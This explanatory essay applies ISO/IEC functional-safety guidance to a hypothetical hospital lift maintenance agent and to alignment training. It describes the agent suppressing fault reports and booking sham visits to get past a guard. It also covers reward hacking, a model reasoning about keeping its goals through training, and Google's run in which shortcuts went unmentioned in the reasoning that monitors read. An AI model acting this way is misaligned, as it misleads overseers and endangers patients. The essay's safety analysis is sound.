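Suppose the lift's brake lining lasts eight years and the lift is meant to run for 20. Fitting a lining that lasts 25 years would be inherently safe design, because nobody would have to remember to replace it. The device that grips the car when the brake slips belongs to the second step, as does an emergency stop button.

The third step might be a sign warning that the car can move while its doors are open. Under Guide 51, a warning should describe the hazard, the harm it can cause and what happens to people who ignore the warning. ISO/IEC also advise leaving out unnecessary information because it makes the essential information less valuable, so one sign probably protects people better than twelve. However well written, a sign can't protect a sedated patient, who is unable to act on it.

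The hospital can take further measures once the lift is in use, such as sending two porters with each bed. Guide 51's examples of risk reduction measures include supervision, the organisation of work and training. "Training" in the guide means teaching people, whereas AI developers use the word for a process that changes the product.

The longer-lasting lining also protects patients from the maintenance agent, because the agent cannot endanger anyone by postponing a replacement that is never needed. Changing the lift can therefore reduce the risk from the agent's goal without changing the agent.

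### Three steps for the maintenance agent

| Step | Possible measure | How it could stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build the agent without any means of closing a report | A later version adds the means |
| Design | Put brake inspections on a fixed timetable outside the agent's control | The hospital drops the timetable to save money |
| Design, arguably | Retrain the agent so that its goal is a sound lift | The agent learns some other goal, or later training changes it |
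| Guard | Block any closure that has no record of a mechanic's visit | The agent books visits too short to find anything |
| Information | Tell the managers that a short fault list does not show a sound lift | The managers forget, or are too busy to check |

Taking away the agent's ability to close reports and adding a guard both stop it from closing reports too early. The guard is an extra component that has to distinguish real visits from sham ones, so the agent might get around it with a sham visit. An agent that can't close reports has no guard to get around, but it can still postpone inspections.

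Information is a particularly weak measure here because patients in the lift doorway will never see the agent's documentation, and the managers who read it are rarely in the doorway.

The hospital can also give the agent instructions, such as never to close a report without a visit. Guide 51 has no category for information addressed to the product. An instruction like this arguably counts as design, because it changes how the product operates. But the agent might ignore it, as some of Vaid's agents ignored an explicit rule, so an assessor should probably trust it about as much as a warning sign, which users might also ignore.

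### Where TR 5469 stops

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats the three steps and assigns functional safety to the second. It "makes no provision of methodology" for AI in the first or third, so it offers no method for deciding whether an agent is safe by design or for checking an AI assistant that explains a machine's dangers to its users.

The limit makes sense for a report on functional safety, but it leaves out most of what AI developers do to make a model behave well, because that work changes the model itself.

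TR 5469 does touch on such work in a passage on *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In its example, a system rewarded for detecting people with a moving camera learns to keep the camera on people it has already found, so it can miss critical events elsewhere. TR 5469 suggests remedies including an independent system that checks whether the rewards are deserved and a score based only on the desired outcome. For the maintenance agent, that could mean scoring the condition of the brake instead of the number of open reports, though improving the score does not guarantee that the agent will learn a better goal.

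### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how closely they involve a protective system. The examples from the lift are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the protective system, and able to make its decisions automatically | AI decides when the gripping device closes |
| A2 | Part of the protective system, without automated decisions | AI diagnoses faults in the device |
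| B1 | Used only to develop a protective system that can then decide automatically | AI helps to write the program that closes the device |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | AI helps to write a program that displays the device's condition |
| C | Outside the protective function, but able to affect it indirectly | AI affects how often the brake slips |
| D | Outside the protective function, and separated so that it has no effect on it | AI counts the lift's passengers |

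A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop and review *Class I* technology under existing functional safety standards. For *Class II*, those standards are enough only when supplemented with additional methods. For *Class III*, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published the report in January 2024. One component can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

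The maintenance agent fits Level C. ISO/IEC's example of that level is AI that raises or lowers the number of times a safety system has to act, and the agent makes the brake slip four times as often. But a note adds that Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk and whose failure is not critical, which makes the level sound milder than it is in this case. The agent can also weaken the gripping device by postponing its tests, but the levels are based on where the AI is and don't reflect how much harm it can do there.

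If the agent is Class III, the hospital has no recognised way to reduce the risk enough at Level C. At Level D, existing methods are sufficient for every class. The hospital could reach Level D by putting brake inspections and device tests on a fixed timetable, so that the agent handles only things like lamps and worn carpet. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning while in use. For this agent, the most useful advice in TR 5469 is therefore to keep it away from the brake, which under Guide 51 is a change to the design of the whole system.

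### Supervision within limits

Where separation is impossible, TR 5469 describes several ways to contain an AI component. Egawa and Mariani (2022) reduce these to three in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, their slides about a draft of the report. A simpler conventional system can take over when something goes wrong, a supervisor can keep the AI within limits, or several AI components can vote. They reserve voting for cases where neither of the other two is available. Voting would be weak protection if the components copied one another's mistakes, as many of Vaid's agents did.

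A *supervision function with constraints*, sometimes called a safety cage, calculates a range of acceptable actions and lets the AI choose within it. If the range is too narrow, the AI can only do what the supervisor would have done anyway, and there is no point in having the AI.

A fixed limit is often not enough because machines take time to respond. Suppose the brake is safe as long as its lining is at least 2 millimetres thick. The lining loses at most 0.1 millimetres a week, and a mechanic can take up to four weeks to arrive. If the supervisor called only when the lining reached 2 millimetres, it could be down to 1.6 when the mechanic arrived. The supervisor must therefore call at 2 + (4 × 0.1), or 2.4 millimetres. For more complicated machines, engineers can use *barrier functions*, a control theory method for finding a region that the system will not leave even under the worst control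 input they allow for.

This protection works whatever the agent's goal is, provided the figures are right and the agent does not supply the thickness readings. But it protects only against wear, and oil on the lining could make the brake slip at any thickness.

A person can also act as the supervisor. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends combining rules with human judgement. Its example, which is close to the maintenance agent, is an AI assistant that approves work automatically but may not approve safety-related activities without human oversight. Closing a report about the brake would be one of those activities.

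However, human oversight can add its own risks. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too cautious, unaware of black ice on the road. A hospital manager could make the same mistake by reopening a lift that the agent had closed because of a fault. ISO/IEC suggest giving the supervisor a simulation that predicts the results of each decision, but this would help the manager only if the simulation included the fault.

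### TS 22440 and IEC Guide 127

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. IET reported that ISO and IEC had approved the work in September 2023 and planned to publish the requirements in 2026. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of part 3 on 11 April 2026. A draft at that stage still needs a vote before publication. Parts 1 and 2 have been in the work programme since May 2024.

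AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the TS 22440 series together, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2. The main change from TR 5469, which only describes methods, is that part 1 will set requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. The scope has grown slightly to include AI that helps verify protective functions and, in parts 2 and 3, the effect of security threats on safety. It remains tied to protective functions, so TS 22440, like TR 5469, will probably not cover the first and third steps.

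IEC Guide 127, published in March 2026, also mainly supplements the second step. Traditional guards keep people and machines apart, whereas Guide 127 is for standards on systems in which people, machines and their surroundings reduce the risk together. It can also cover safeguards that users add themselves. In the hospital, the lift's gripping device might hold the car until a sensor detects that the doorway is empty and the porter confirms that the bed is clear.

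The scope of Guide 127 does not mention AI, but shared protection raises a problem for the maintenance agent. A porter who reports uneven stopping contributes to the lift's safety, and that contribution is lost if the agent closes the report. A committee drafting a standard for such a system would need to specify which messages one participant may suppress without the others knowing.

### Whether alignment training is inherently safe design

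Alignment training means training an AI system to have the goal its developer intends. Developers already treat training as an early line of defence. The mitigations chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training first, then safeguards that act while the model runs, then monitoring after launch.

Guide 51's definition of inherently safe design seems to cover training. The definition includes eliminating a hazard by changing a product's "design or operating characteristics", and training changes the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. If the maintenance agent's goal is the hazard, replacing it with the goal of keeping the lift in sound condition would remove the hazard, leaving no separate guard that could fail. The agent would have the new goal in every hospital that used it, and the goal would also protect people from faults in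 equipment, such as door locks, that nobody had thought to guard.

It is difficult to confirm that the agent's goal has changed. Under clause 6.4, standards should give guidance on validating risk reduction measures, including ways to test whether they work. ISO/IEC also recommend verifiable requirements, such as a stopping distance for a vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour. An engineer can measure how quickly a new brake lining wears, but tests of the agent show only its behaviour, which may be different in the hospital if it recognises the tests.

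When tests are unreliable, the natural alternative is to inspect the agent's internal workings, though Guide 51 does not require this for any product. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests that engineers could in theory treat an AI system as Class I if they could explain its behaviour completely. It warns that explaining part of a neural network is not enough, because unexplained processes elsewhere in the network can invalidate the explanation.

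Nobody can yet fully explain a large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced that the company's interpretability team was moving away from that aim because it had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors that rely on such tools. However, the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In Guide 51's terms, they are improving the guards but cannot yet validate the design.

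The effects of training may also fail to last, and Guide 51 puts design first because of its durability. Changing a lift's buttons does not make the lining wear faster, but in a trained model the same parameters affect many kinds of behaviour, so teaching the agent to write clearer messages could also change how it handles inspections.

A third difficulty is that an AI model, unlike an ordinary engineered product, may react to its own redesign. In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve a bad goal. If a model behaved well in training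 to keep such a goal from changing, the redesign would appear to have succeeded even though the hazard remained.

Alignment training is therefore the right kind of measure for the first step, but it does not yet justify the confidence behind Guide 51's preference for design. That preference is based on experience with products whose built-in features engineers could check and expect to last. Engineers can check that the agent no longer has permission to close reports, and they can expect that restriction to last. They cannot yet do either for the effects of retraining, although better inspection tools could change that.

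### Google's training error

Clause 6.3.2 of Guide 51 warns designers not to reduce one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. A training penalty at Google may have done this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's full report. The run was small, and no released model came from it.

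Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

If the signs in the solutions fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61 percent fall therefore exaggerates even the decline in mentioned shortcuts, probably because the model discussed them in fewer words.

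In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, but it does not show that the pressure also caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned a high score.

The main damage was to a possible guard, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Such a monitor can catch only the shortcuts that appear in the reasoning, and by the end it would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts. A measure meant to improve the model's design would thus have weakened the second step, guarding against the hazard. TR 5469 anticipates this kind of interference. It notes that safety measures in conventional software are usually designed not to interfere with each other, so engineers can test each one separately. But in a trained model, data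 added to reduce one risk also affects the measures against others.

Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy gives up one way of discouraging shortcuts so that the reasoning stays useful as evidence. It removes one pressure on a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, but does not guarantee that the reasoning is complete. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew because the relevant test did not exist when the model came out.

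### Guarding against training that failed

An assessor who is unsure whether a model's training worked can choose guards that would be sufficient if it had failed. Suppose the developer retrains the maintenance agent, and the assessor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its goal is now a sound lift. Without the gripping device, the lift injures 0.1 people a year if the training worked and 0.4 if it did not. The expected number of injuries is (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.4), or 0.16 a year, so an assessor who assumed the training had worked would underestimate the risk by more than a third.

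The gripping device makes injuries 200 times rarer, which reduces the two figures to 0.0005 and 0.002 injuries a year. The difference between success and failure shrinks from 0.3 injuries a year to 0.0015, so the hospital can tolerate much more doubt about the agent's goal. This works only if the agent doesn't schedule the device's tests and doesn't let the brake slip more often because the device is there.

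The developer should still try to correct the goal first, because the device protects only the people in one lift doorway. But the hospital should not remove the device just because the retraining appears to have worked. ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly prefers a system that stays safe when its AI fails over one that relies only on better AI.
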